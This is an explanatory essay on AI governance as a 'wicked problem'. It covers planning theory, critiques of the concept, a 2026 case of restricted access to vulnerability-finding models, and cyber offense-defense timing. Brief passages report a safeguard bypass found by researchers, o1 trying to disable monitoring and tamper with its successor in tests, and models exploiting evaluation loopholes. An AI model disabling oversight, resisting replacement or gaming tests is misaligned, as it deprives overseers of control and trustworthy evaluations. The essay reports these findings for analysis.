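# Why AI governance is a wicked problem: dual-use uncertainty, competition and trust in governments

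## What makes a problem wicked

A wicked problem is a policy problem with no definitive statement, no clear end point, and no solution that people can try without lasting consequences. Poverty and street crime are the standard examples. A tame problem may be as hard or harder, but its statement is clear and people can recognize a correct solution. Horst Rittel, who taught design at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term "wicked" in the 1960s. He and Melvin Webber, a professor of city planning there, defined it fully in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), an article about why experts kept failing at social policy.

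Writers have since extended the idea from city planning to climate change and, more recently, to AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that determine how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. A government can hire specialists to solve a tame problem and wait for the answer, but for a wicked problem it gets several answers, each based on a different idea of what the problem is, and has to choose one and live with the results.

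### The case against planning as engineering

The term appeared in print before Rittel and Webber's article. C. West Churchman, a systems theorist at Berkeley, heard Rittel use it in a seminar and wrote about it in the journal *Management Science*. *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967) applies the term to social problems that are poorly formulated, where the information is confusing, the many clients and decision makers hold conflicting values, and the proposed solutions often turn out worse than the symptoms.

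Churchman criticized operations research, the use of mathematical models to find the best way of running a factory or a supply line. He complained that its practitioners would carve off a piece of a wicked problem, solve that piece, and leave the rest to a manager. This made the whole problem seem tamer than it was. He concluded that anyone who tames part of a wicked problem, but not the whole, is morally wrong. He knew this would look ridiculous to people who had been taught to attempt only what is feasible. He also thought it a weak defense that an honest analyst can tell the manager what remains undone, because a large computer program and months of expensive data collection give an impression of completeness that a spoken caveat does not remove.

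Rittel and Webber presented an early version of their argument to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1969, when American planners, teachers and police faced open protest from the people they served. Rittel and Webber credited earlier generations of professionals with paving the streets, piping in clean water and housing nearly everyone. People broadly agreed on those goals, so the remaining task was to reach them efficiently. By the late 1960s the professions had moved on to crime, poverty and unequal schooling, and their earlier methods stopped working.

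The article gives two reasons for this. First, the causes of social problems are so entangled that nobody can isolate one problem and solve it separately. Second, a society of many groups has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of fairness, so calling a policy "optimal" means nothing until someone has decided whose interests count and how much. Better data and forecasts would make the entangled causes easier to deal with, but would not settle the disagreement over values.

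Rittel and Webber's example of a tame problem is a chess player trying to reach checkmate in five moves. The board shows everything relevant, the rules fix the legal moves, and any competent player can check the answer. Their example of a wicked problem is crime in the streets. People disagree about which acts should be crimes, how much crime a city should tolerate, and whether the trouble lies with policing, guns, jobs or upbringing, and no outcome counts as having solved it. Churchman had explained "wicked" as mischievous and even evil. Rittel and Webber used the word without implying bad intent, as in a vicious circle or a tricky leprechaun.

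### The ten properties

Their definition lists ten properties, and most of them depend on the first, which is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. Poverty is an example. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask why incomes are low, and the reason may be a weak regional economy or a workforce without the right skills. If the reason is skills, schools become part of the problem, and then perhaps health. Once the planner has traced poverty to a cause that somebody could act on, the statement of the problem already contains its remedy. Engineers usually understand the task first, then gather information, then work out a solution. That sequence fails here because nobody knows which information to gather without some remedy in mind. An official considering job training will survey skills, while one considering cash payments will survey incomes, and they can still disagree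 about what to do even if both surveys are accurate.

Wicked problems also lack a stopping rule. Someone solving an equation knows when they have finished, but a planner stops because money, time or patience has run out. Third, solutions are good or bad, not true or false. Chemists can settle whether a proposed structure for a compound is correct, regardless of who checks it, but people judge a housing plan according to their interests and convictions. Fourth, a solution has no immediate or ultimate test. A chess player can see immediately whether a line of play ends in mate, but a policy has consequences for years, and later harms can outweigh all its earlier benefits.

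Rittel and Webber's fifth property is that every attempt at a wicked problem is a one-shot operation. In chess, mathematics or mechanical design, people can make attempts without penalty, since a lost game doesn't affect other games or anyone who does not play. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then take it back. Families have moved, shops have closed and the money has been spent. Demolition would not restore the neighborhood, and would start new disputes just as wicked as the old ones. Rittel and Webber called these lasting effects "traces". People do learn from the attempt, but its failures harm those who have to live with it. Some attempts are easier to reverse than a freeway; a bus company, for example, can withdraw a bad timetable within weeks.

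Sixth, nobody can list all the possible solutions to a wicked problem, whereas chess allows only a finite number of moves. The paper's somewhat mischievous suggestions for reducing street crime include disarming the police, repealing the laws that make certain acts crimes, and giving free loot to would-be thieves. People can rely only on judgment to decide which ideas to consider. Seventh, every wicked problem is essentially unique. A city planning a subway may have a layout like San Francisco's, but its people may commute so differently that San Francisco's solution would fail there.

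The eighth property is that any wicked problem can count as a symptom of another. Street crime, for example, may be a symptom of moral decay, poverty, or wealth. The civic-studies scholar Peter Levine describes the underlying model as a network of causes and effects with no root, in which people can intervene at many points and argue endlessly about which one is the center. Working on a lower-level problem is not a safe choice either, because a small improvement there can make the larger problem harder to address.

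People can explain street crime by too few police, too many police, too many guns, bad laws or too little opportunity, and each explanation points to a different remedy. In the sciences, an experiment would eventually eliminate some of these explanations. Rittel and Webber used an invented case to show why this rarely happens in policy. Suppose a city blames crime on a shortage of police and hires more officers. Over the following years arrests rise, and so do offenses, though slightly more slowly than the national economy grows. Supporters of the plan can point to the arrests as evidence that it worked. They can explain the offenses by saying that crime would have risen faster without the new officers, that criminals happened to arrive from elsewhere, or that the effects need more time. Any of these replies might be right, so the results don't rule out the explanation. According to Rittel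 and Webber, analysts choose between explanations mostly on the basis of the outlook they already had.

The tenth property, which follows from the rest, is that the planner has no right to be wrong. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis fails, because refuting hypotheses is how science advances, but planners are accountable for how their plans affect people.

Three of the ten properties matter most. If stating the problem already selects the solution, and the choice of explanation decides the remedy, then analysis cannot settle the matter in advance. If every attempt also has lasting effects, people cannot freely use trial and error to settle it. They then have to rely on political judgment and exercise it repeatedly on the same problem.

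### Super wicked problems

Levin, Cashore and colleagues (2012) remarked in *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* that this definition arguably fits most policy problems. Other critics have made this objection much more forcefully. Levin and colleagues wanted a narrower class of problems for climate change, and defined it by four further features.

Time to limit climate change is running out. In ordinary politics the losing side can try again. The American campaign for universal health care, for example, failed in 1993 and resumed under President Obama with a different result. Advocates of cutting emissions cannot count on a second attempt, because the atmosphere responds to emissions regardless of any compromise among legislators. The people who want to end the problem also help cause it. Every campaigner against climate change heats a home or travels, and in the United States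 homes produced about 17 percent of carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles another 20 percent. Central authority is weak or absent, so states and whole industries have to coordinate without anyone who can compel them to.

The remaining feature is that policies discount the future irrationally. Most people reasonably prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, but Levin and colleagues meant a preference that changes as the date approaches. A smoker cares a good deal whether the next cigarette comes today or tomorrow, but hardly at all whether it comes in a year or in a year and a day. The smoker can therefore sincerely plan to quit next year, then find the craving just as immediate when next year arrives. Governments postpone emissions cuts in the same way. At the Durban talks in December 2011, they agreed on a roadmap to a legal framework that might not bind anyone until 2020,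 later than the date by which scientists suggested emissions had to peak.

The four features reinforce one another. A strong authority could make up for short-sightedness by holding countries to their promises, and short-sightedness would do less damage if time were unlimited. This is why the four authors looked for policies that start small, gain support over time and constrain future governments.

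### The vocabulary of AI governance

An AI model is a computer program that performs tasks such as writing text or code. Most of today's models learn to do this from data, by adjusting an enormous set of numbers called weights. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can run it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing if better ones appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. Anyone can then run and modify their own copy, and nobody else can refuse their requests or cut them off. The company behind a closed model keeps the weights on computers it controls and customers send it their requests, so it can refuse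 a request or cut a customer off.

Coordinated safety policy means precautions that several companies or governments take together, such as running the same tests before every release, so that none falls behind by being careful alone. Much of it concerns dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both good and harm. The one that troubled governments most in 2026 was finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an attacker in. Defenders and attackers search for these flaws in much the same way, but defenders repair the ones they find, while attackers can exploit any they find first.

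### A tame task and a wicked one

AI has made some tame problems look almost easy. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2, and mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove it. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that its new models had formalized the proof in 30 hours (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language exact enough for a program to check each step. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches Fermat's, but after that the program either accepts or rejects the proof, so it is clear when the work is finished, and a failed attempt uses only computing time.

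Fixing a known software flaw is tame in the same way. An engineer reproduces the attack, changes the code and runs the attack again. If the attack fails and the program still works, the flaw is gone.

Deciding who may use a model that finds unknown flaws is a separate problem. Anthropic at first let only about 200 organizations, including the US government, try a preview of one such model, Mythos (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*). The preview had identified thousands of vulnerabilities. On June 9, 2026, the company released a newer model in two forms: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg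 that the Commerce Department had sent the order (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The order treated the problem as one of foreign access, and its remedy was a rule about nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the problem differently. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to point out several vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had a stake in the answer, tested other models and found that less capable ones, including models from rival companies, could identify the same flaws. On that view, the danger lay in how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and the remedy was better safeguards and a common scale for grading bypasses. Anyone whose networks the model might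 have helped to protect could give a third description, in which the danger is unrepaired software and the remedy is to give access to as many defenders as possible. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access in June, while Constantin found that the American firms Dragos and Cisco had kept the preview. All three descriptions fit the facts, and each leads to a different policy, as one would expect from Rittel and Webber's first and ninth properties.

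The government lifted the order on June 30 and public access to Fable returned the next day, but conditions had changed since June 9. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often. It had also promised designated government partners expanded early access to future models with comparable security implications. The classifier is an example of Churchman's carved-off piece, because blocking one known technique is a tame task with a measurable result, and it left open who should have the model. The case also seems to fit Levin and colleagues' account, since the company that made the hazard was also designing the safeguards and drafting the scale for judging their failures.

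In November, organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply for the less restricted version. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced its extension to vetted American public-sector security teams. These answers are temporary, and the next, more capable model will reopen the question of who should have access.

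### Three obstacles

The case shows, on a small scale, the three obstacles to coordinated safety policy. The first is dangerous capabilities, because without them nobody would need to control anything. Nobody can say in advance how much a capability will help or harm, so officials have to act before the evidence is strong and risk either useless rules or serious damage. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

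The company that built a model is the obvious one to control it, but competition limits what that company can achieve. Anthropic could restrict its own model but not the rival models that found the same flaws, and a company that holds back alone may lose customers without making anyone safer. States face a similar difficulty with one another. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of frontier models.

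Only governments can impose such rules, so the third obstacle is whether people can trust governments with this power. The June order affected users worldwide on national security grounds. Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* that the US government had not published the order's text.

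## Disputes over the concept and its use for AI

Calling AI governance wicked is informative only if the word distinguishes some policy problems from others. Policy scholars have long disagreed about whether it does, partly because the term is now used so widely. Pesch and Vermaas (2020), in *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, counted more than 15,000 references to Rittel and Webber's 1973 article. People have applied the article's central idea to corporate strategy, software design, poverty and climate change.

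### Too strict or too loose

Rittel and Webber list ten properties of wicked problems but don't say how many a problem must have. If it must have all ten, few problems qualify. Food policy, for example, might not qualify, even though people disagree about genetically modified crops, local farming and safety rules. The underlying task, growing enough safe and nutritious food for everyone, is fairly clear, and success is recognizable because people either have enough to eat or they don't. On this reading, food policy lacks the first property (no definitive formulation) and probably the third (solutions are good or bad, not true or false).

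Someone else could object that feeding people crops they consider unsafe is not a success, in which case food policy has both properties again. The list doesn't settle which reading is right because it lacks what social scientists call coding rules, instructions precise enough that two people who examine the same case will classify it the same way.

For *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, Peters and Tarpey surveyed policy experts, who saw few problems, if any, as having all the attributes of a wicked problem. This is only indirect evidence about the problems themselves, since the survey measures perceptions, and without coding rules two experts can mean different things by the same property. Still, it counts against applying the label freely. Peters and Tarpey concluded that the concept is no use for strictly classifying problems, but that single attributes still help people understand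 a problem and design a response. For example, an official who knows that a measure will be hard to undo has reason to start small, whether or not the other nine properties apply.

John Alford and Brian Head distinguish degrees and forms of wickedness instead of treating it as all or nothing. ANZSOG, a school for public managers in Australia and New Zealand, summarized their 2017 article for officials. People who see all wicked problems as alike tend to treat them all alike, which is unlikely to work for any particular problem. Distinguishing degrees keeps the word usable, but if almost every problem is somewhat wicked, anyone who uses the word has to explain how wicked a given problem is, in what respect, and compared with what.

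In June 2026, Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco published a framework that drops the word "wicked" and places problems on two scales. System complexity measures how many parts interact and how unpredictably, and stakeholder divergence measures how far the people involved differ in their values, knowledge and power. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) illustrates the framework with the COVID-19 pandemic. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown is low on both scales. Allocating hospital resources is complex but not much disputed, so modeling helps a great deal. Remote-work policy is less complex but more disputed, so officials have to focus on the people involved. Protecting the public's mental health is high on both scales. The scales help officials see why a problem is difficult, which the label "wicked" does not. But the framework has no separate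 scale for irreversibility, one of the main features that distinguished a freeway from a game of chess.

### The picture of science

In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos object to the contrast between wicked and tame problems on which the concept rests. They argue that the tame problem was a simplified model of engineering, which may have suited a dispute with American planners in the 1960s but describes science poorly.

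Natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and test. One is equilibrium climate sensitivity, the amount the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Researchers' choices in modeling it look technical but affect later results that matter morally and politically. Newman and Head's *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* also questions the division between technical and social problems, using climate change, genetically modified foods and fracking, disputes in which scientific knowledge is central. If that division doesn't hold, fewer problems are tame than Rittel and Webber supposed. That would weaken their contrast between tame and wicked problems, but it would not make social policy easier.

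Arrhenius and Roussos have a stronger point about the social sciences. Rittel and Webber wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy was "bound to fail". In 2019, the economists Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee won the Nobel memorial prize for using field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. Researchers typically offer a program to randomly chosen people or villages and compare them with others that did not receive it.

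Rittel and Webber imagined a city that hired more police. If the city had sent the new officers to randomly chosen districts, the other districts would have shown roughly what happens without extra police, and supporters of the plan would have found it much harder to claim that crime would otherwise have risen faster. So the ninth property, that people can choose whichever explanation they like, was partly a result of the limited methods available in 1973.

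Experiments can show whether a program raises incomes, but not whether raising incomes is the right goal. An essay on the LSE Impact Blog (2022) similarly distinguishes issues that officials can sometimes settle quickly, because they agree on the evidence and hardly differ in their values, from those that combine complexity, uncertain knowledge and conflicting values, for which the standard procedures do not produce effective solutions. An experiment also requires many similar units and a measure that can be applied to only some of them, which is possible with the districts of a city but not with the atmosphere. Arrhenius and Roussos are probably right that far fewer problems are wicked than people claim, but their examples leave room for some that are.

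They also object to the list itself, which they consider a mixture of truisms, general facts about decision-making and confused points. Depending on how broadly the list is read, either every social problem is wicked or almost none are. Scholars have tried to repair the list by shortening it, but this has left many competing definitions, so readers have to work out which one a writer means. Arrhenius and Roussos conclude that "wicked" is "nothing more than a dramatic label". This criticism is fair when a writer only applies the word, but much weaker when the writer names a particular property and gives evidence for it.

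Turnbull and Hoppe's *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* (2018) rejects the concept of wicked problems on philosophical and practical grounds and proposes "problematicity" instead. Problematicity is the distance between the people inquiring into a problem. This distance is mainly political and consists of differences in ideas, interests, institutions and practices. A problem becomes highly problematic only when the parties keep these distances so wide that they cannot reach even partial answers. Practitioners respond by breaking the problem into smaller questions, settling some and reopening others until they have something they can act on.

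This explains how the same issue can become easier without any new discovery, because the parties disagree less than they did. The explanation works less well when ignorance is the main obstacle. Even if every government and company agreed tomorrow on what they wanted from AI, they would still not know what the next model could do.

Some defenders of the concept want to reform it. The first generation of wicked-problem scholars treated these problems as a special category that needed special collaborative processes. Head thinks this isolated the study of wicked problems from ordinary policy analysis, and he wants to connect the two. That seems sensible, because policy analysts already have methods for dealing with uncertainty, disagreement and delayed effects, and they can use them without first proving that a problem belongs to a special class.

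### The three planning dilemmas

Pesch and Vermaas also defend Rittel and Webber by shifting attention from the ten properties to three dilemmas at the end of the 1973 article. The dilemmas are that no theory of the public good is acceptable to all of society, that no better planning method can stop wicked problems from being wicked, and that no theory settles what is fair when groups with different values all demand equal treatment. Pesch and Vermaas remark that none of the papers they had read explicitly mentioned these dilemmas, though they admit their reading was not exhaustive.

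Pesch and Vermaas use the dilemmas to criticize popular ways of coping with wickedness. Splitting a problem among several agencies makes each part more manageable, but the agencies then have to coordinate. Even small steps raise expectations and create dependencies that may be impossible to undo, and some problems, such as global warming, need more drastic action. Calling a policy an experiment also raises a moral problem, because the people affected bear real consequences while officials can avoid responsibility by saying it was only a trial. Pesch and Vermaas do not reject experiments, but they insist that whoever runs one remains answerable for the results.

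Pesch and Vermaas propose that officials learn from opposition. A protest can show that a decision put one value above another, and that somebody still cares about the other. Officials who treat protest as illegitimate create the distrust they fear. This advice can help officials find out whom their rules have harmed, but it gives them no way to judge which protesters are right. Pesch and Vermaas themselves mention campaigns against vaccination, and listening carefully to those objections would not make them correct. The dilemmas also apply to nearly everything a government does in a divided society, so they describe the conditions under which officials make AI policy but cannot show that it is more wicked than housing or tax policy.

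### Who has called AI governance wicked

Writers on AI have used the term for quite different reasons. In *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, Gruetzemacher (2018) started from the concept of super wicked problems, which Levin and colleagues had developed for climate change. Gruetzemacher placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match or surpass people across many kinds of task, at the top of a three-level hierarchy. The middle level contains problems of existing, narrower AI, such as mass job losses and military use, which Gruetzemacher considered as difficult as climate change. Algorithmic accountability and the automation of health care are at the bottom, as ordinary wicked problems.

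Gruetzemacher then checked AGI, job losses and military AI against the four super wicked features. One feature, that those who want to end the problem also cause it, fits well. Customers who buy AI products help pay for further development, much as climate campaigners add to emissions by heating their homes, and states that might accept limits on military AI have reason to develop it fully first.

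The evidence that time is running out is weaker. For AGI, it was a survey in which most experts expected it within 100 years, which is too long a span to serve as a deadline. Some experts have since shortened their forecasts, so the argument is stronger now than it was in 2018. Even so, a forecast of when someone might build AGI is a different kind of limit from the physical limits of the atmosphere.

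Discounting fits AI even less well. Gruetzemacher thought people were unlikely to delay technologies that would improve their lives for the sake of longer-term benefits. That is ordinary impatience, though it may be unwise. Levin and colleagues meant something more specific, as when a smoker plans to quit but changes his mind when the time comes. Showing this for AI would require an example of a government or company that committed to a future precaution and abandoned it as the date approached.

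The remaining feature is the absence of a central authority. Gruetzemacher pointed out that no intergovernmental body was dedicated to safe AGI, mass automation or military AI, although diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations. That was only the situation in 2018, and governments can create new bodies. Gruetzemacher was pessimistic that they would, writing that history offers no examples of large-scale global cooperation and that recent climate efforts perhaps come closest. The claim about history is wrong, because countries cooperated to eradicate smallpox and, under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Gruetzemacher's better argument is that everyone gains from cooperation on climate change, whereas some parties may do better by refusing to cooperate on AI.

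The paper's most original claim is that these problems are entangled. For example, mass unemployment might help elect a government that abandons earlier AI safety agreements, and military research might produce tiny drones that spies could use to steal from AI projects. Gruetzemacher suggested that several entangled super wicked problems might deserve their own class, a "super, super wicked problem", but conceded that the distinction may not matter. It probably doesn't, because under Rittel and Webber's eighth property every wicked problem can already be a symptom of another. The examples are scenarios, and the paper doesn't estimate how likely they are. They still give a practical reason to consider AI problems together, since a policy that works for one can fail because of another.

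Gurumurthy and Chami (2019), in *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance*, approached the subject from the perspective of developing countries. They work at IT for Change, which studies digital technology and social justice, and wrote the paper for the India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They reviewed debates about human rights, jobs, the public sphere and weapons, and found that all four neglected economic power. A few corporations hold the data from which they build AI systems, and use the resulting advantage to collect more data and keep competitors out.

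Farming illustrates the argument. Sensors and drones can gather information about soil, climate and the use of seed and fertilizer. This information need not identify anyone, so privacy law may not apply, but a large agricultural company can still use it to manipulate the markets where small farmers buy their supplies. A rule against biased algorithms would not help either, because the company could treat all farmers the same and still leave them with worse choices. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore wanted countries to have sovereign rights over data collected in their territory, under a binding global framework. They also proposed requiring companies above a certain market share to open their data to competitors, and preventing national executives from having sole control of public AI systems.

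This is a serious argument about AI governance, but it has little to do with wickedness. The word appears in the title and again in the last sentence, where it describes development. Gurumurthy and Chami never define it and do not cite Rittel and Webber. They also trace very different troubles to one underlying cause and derive remedies from it, whereas Rittel and Webber denied that a wicked problem has a single correct diagnosis. The paper is more useful as an example of Rittel and Webber's ninth property. Someone who thinks the problem is bias will ask for fairer data and audits, while someone who thinks it is ownership will ask who controls the data.

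The fullest application of the original list is *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025), which applies all ten properties to AGI. Doker wrote that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, but Gruetzemacher had done so seven years earlier.

Doker relies heavily on the difficulty of defining intelligence in discussing the first property. Psychologists disagree about whether people have one general intelligence or several kinds, and AI researchers disagree about which abilities a machine would need to count as generally intelligent. But an unsettled definition of intelligence does not by itself make the policy problem unsettled, because legislators can regulate systems by what they do without deciding what intelligence is. The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and Doker herself observes that this wording seems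 to avoid the notion of intelligence.

Doker gives better evidence later, under the ninth property, by asking whether AGI is a technical problem for engineers, an economic problem of jobs and inequality, a political problem of who controls it, or a danger that calls for a ban. People who agree on the definition of AGI could still disagree about this, and their answers would lead to different policies.

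Doker also misapplies the property of having no stopping rule. Rittel and Webber meant that planners' work has no natural end, but Doker applies the property to the technology, which may continue to improve indefinitely and may resist attempts to switch it off. In support, Doker cites Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1 model. When instructed to pursue a goal at all costs, the model tried to disable monitoring in 5 percent of cases and to tamper with its successor in 2 percent. These results matter for safety, but they concern control of a machine. Even if engineers built a system that reliably accepted shutdown, governments would still have to decide who may use it and for what. Conversely, regulators could have endless work, as they have had with cars, even if the technology stopped improving.

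Doker gives a more persuasive example of irreversibility in the AI Act, which does not mention AGI. Other countries copy European law, and a bill submitted to Turkey's parliament in June 2024 drew on the Act, so an omission can spread to places where European legislators cannot correct it. Still, parliaments can amend their laws, so this is closer to a damaging mistake than to a permanent one. Doker's other example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon posting racist messages, which led Microsoft to shut it down quickly. Doker argues that a version with general intelligence might have resisted. That may be true, but it is a hypothetical example of irreversibility, and Microsoft was able to shut down the real Tay.

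Doker also cites the legal scholar Gary Marchant for the view that all new technologies pose wicked problems. If Marchant is right, the label does not distinguish AI from other new technologies, and Doker's claim that AGI is an exceptional wicked problem needs further support. The practical advice, to combine several imperfect strategies and revise them without waiting for a complete framework, is reasonable, but it would also be reasonable for many problems that nobody calls wicked.

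### A test for each property

The mistakes and successes in these arguments suggest examining each property and each of the four super wicked features separately, and asking three questions about each.

Some properties of wicked problems may apply to almost all policy. Schools, roads and armies have no stopping rule either, since no government finishes with them, and ministers in every department have to answer for their mistakes. Such properties may describe AI governance accurately, but by themselves they give no reason to single AI out.

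**Is it markedly stronger for AI?** A property can be common and still vary greatly in strength. For example, a freeway is much harder to undo than a bus timetable. AI has to be compared with something specific, and medicines, aircraft and nuclear power are fairer comparisons than street crime because they are also technologies that companies or states developed and governments then had to regulate. The evidence should come as far as possible from existing AI systems. Arguments about a future AGI can add to it, but they depend on assumptions about what it would be like.

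If a feasible institution would remove one of the properties that make a problem wicked, the difficulty is a missing institution that people can build, and calling it wicked may discourage them from trying. An institution counts as feasible here if governments have built something similar under comparable conditions. That excludes a world government and any agency that would work only if every company and state stopped competing. Drug trials are an example of a feasible institution. Manufacturers once sold new medicines without testing them properly, and patients discovered the dangers by taking them. Many countries now require trials before sale, so companies discover many of the failures among a limited number of volunteers. Trials miss some rare and delayed harms, but they have made selling a medicine much less of a one-shot operation.

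A property supports the claim that AI governance is unusually wicked if it is uncommon elsewhere or markedly stronger for AI, and if no feasible institution would remove it. Institutions will often remove only part of a difficulty, and then only the remaining part counts. Careful people can still disagree, because applying these criteria takes judgment. But they would disagree about something specific, such as whether trials before release could do for AI models what they have done for medicines, and evidence about models and institutions could change their minds.

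## Dual-use capabilities and what cannot be known about them

The search for software flaws was dual-use long before AI. According to NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, the latest models will let malicious actors exploit newly found flaws faster and on a larger scale than before.

"General-purpose" describes how many kinds of task a model can do, which is separate from whether it is dual-use. A chatbot that translates, summarizes and plans holidays is general-purpose even if nobody could do serious damage with it, while a narrow program that only designs proteins may be dual-use. "Misuse" describes what a person does with a model. If a thief and a hospital's security team ask a model to search the same program for flaws, it may give both the same answer, but only the thief is misusing it. A company could prevent this misuse by removing the model's ability to find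 flaws, but the hospital would lose that ability too.

### What tests can settle

Uncertainty about a dual-use model has three parts: what it can do, who will use it and for what, and whether attackers or defenders will gain more once both have adapted. Testing before release mainly helps with what the model can do.

Testing helps most when the model succeeds, because success shows that the model has the capability. Britain's AI Security Institute builds practice networks, known as ranges, and measures how well models can break into them. Two models recently solved the hardest one, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). On December 1, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install software patches within hours.

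Finding no dangerous ability in a test is weaker evidence than finding one. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Models can also become more capable after release, when people connect them to other software. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) described the importance of "harnesses", programs that guide a model's actions, manage its memory and determine when a person has to step in. With a good harness, even an older model can become a powerful hacking tool. A test therefore measures a model together with the software the testers chose to give it.

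Tests can also have consequences outside the laboratory. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. These tests were not quite the consequence-free attempts that Rittel and Webber associated with tame problems.

Officials can therefore learn less from testing a model before release than from a drug trial. A drug trial measures roughly what they want to know, the drug's effect on patients, and most illnesses do not adapt once the drug is on sale. A model's effect on security depends on how attackers and defenders use it, and they respond both to the release and to each other.

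*AI under great uncertainty* (Nordström, 2021) divides this ignorance more precisely, using a classification by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. More information can often reduce factual uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world. It may do little to reduce possibilistic uncertainty, about what could happen at all, or interactional uncertainty, about how other people will act. Uncertainty about what a model can do is partly factual, but uncertainty about who will use it and who will gain is largely interactional.

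Nordström, writing about governments' own use of AI, concluded that nobody should expect time or new information to resolve the uncertainty in AI policy. That seems too pessimistic for cyberattacks. In an earlier forecast covering the period to 2027, the NCSC predicted that most groups outside the most capable states would almost certainly use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and attackers have since done so. Forecasters could foresee the general pattern, but not the date or the amount of damage.

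### Finding and fixing flaws

The offense-defense balance describes whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more after both have adapted. For software flaws, it depends on whether defenders can find a flaw, write a patch and get every affected organization to install it before attackers find and use the same flaw.

Suppose 1,000 organizations run a program with one serious flaw. The numbers below are invented, and each entry is the day an event happens.

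| Situation | Defenders find the flaw | Patch is ready | Last organization installs it | Attackers find the flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 100 | 120 | 150 | 180 | All safe, 30 days to spare |
| Both sides have AI | 10 | 20 | 50 | 18 | Slowest organization exposed for 32 days |
| Both have AI, and patching is much faster | 10 | 12 | 17 | 18 | All safe, 1 day to spare |
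| Both have AI, but defenders get it 40 days earlier | 10 | 20 | 50 | 58 | All safe, 8 days to spare |

In the second row, AI makes both sides search ten times as fast and halves the time it takes to write the patch. Defenders gain at least as much as attackers at every step AI affects, but they lose anyway because installing the patch still takes 30 days.

Let D be the day defenders find the flaw, A the day attackers find it, and F the number of days defenders need to write and install the fix. In general, everyone is safe if F is less than the defenders' lead, A − D. If AI makes both sides search k times as fast, the lead shrinks to (A − D)/k. Here it falls from 80 days to 8, while the fix still takes 40. Defenders can either get the fix below 8 days, as in the third row, or get the model early. A head start of h days increases their lead to (A − D)/k + h, which is 48 days in the last row.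 This is the main argument for giving defenders a model before anyone else, and it works only if attackers have no equally good model of their own.

Installing patches is hard to speed up. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that this was one reason AI would help attackers more in the short term. An attack either works or fails, and automated systems do well with clear signals. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and defenders do it on systems that people are using. A patch that cuts staff off from their network causes the disruption the defender wanted to prevent, so a person has to weigh each change and answer for it. Martin reported that Chismon quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

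In Rittel and Webber's terms, breaking into a system is close to a tame problem. Repairing the code is also tame, but deciding when a hospital can interrupt its work to install the repair is not. If AI improves fastest at tasks whose results a machine can check, it may help attackers first, even if its developers want the opposite. Hurried repairs are dangerous too. Johnson noted that by November, American policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from widespread patching of flaws AI had found.

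AI may still help defenders more than attackers in the long run. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They also argued that AI already gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have built up for years, and that defenders can use this "defenders' window" to make computer systems much more secure, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some of the signatories sell these models, so they had an interest in describing them as useful for defense.

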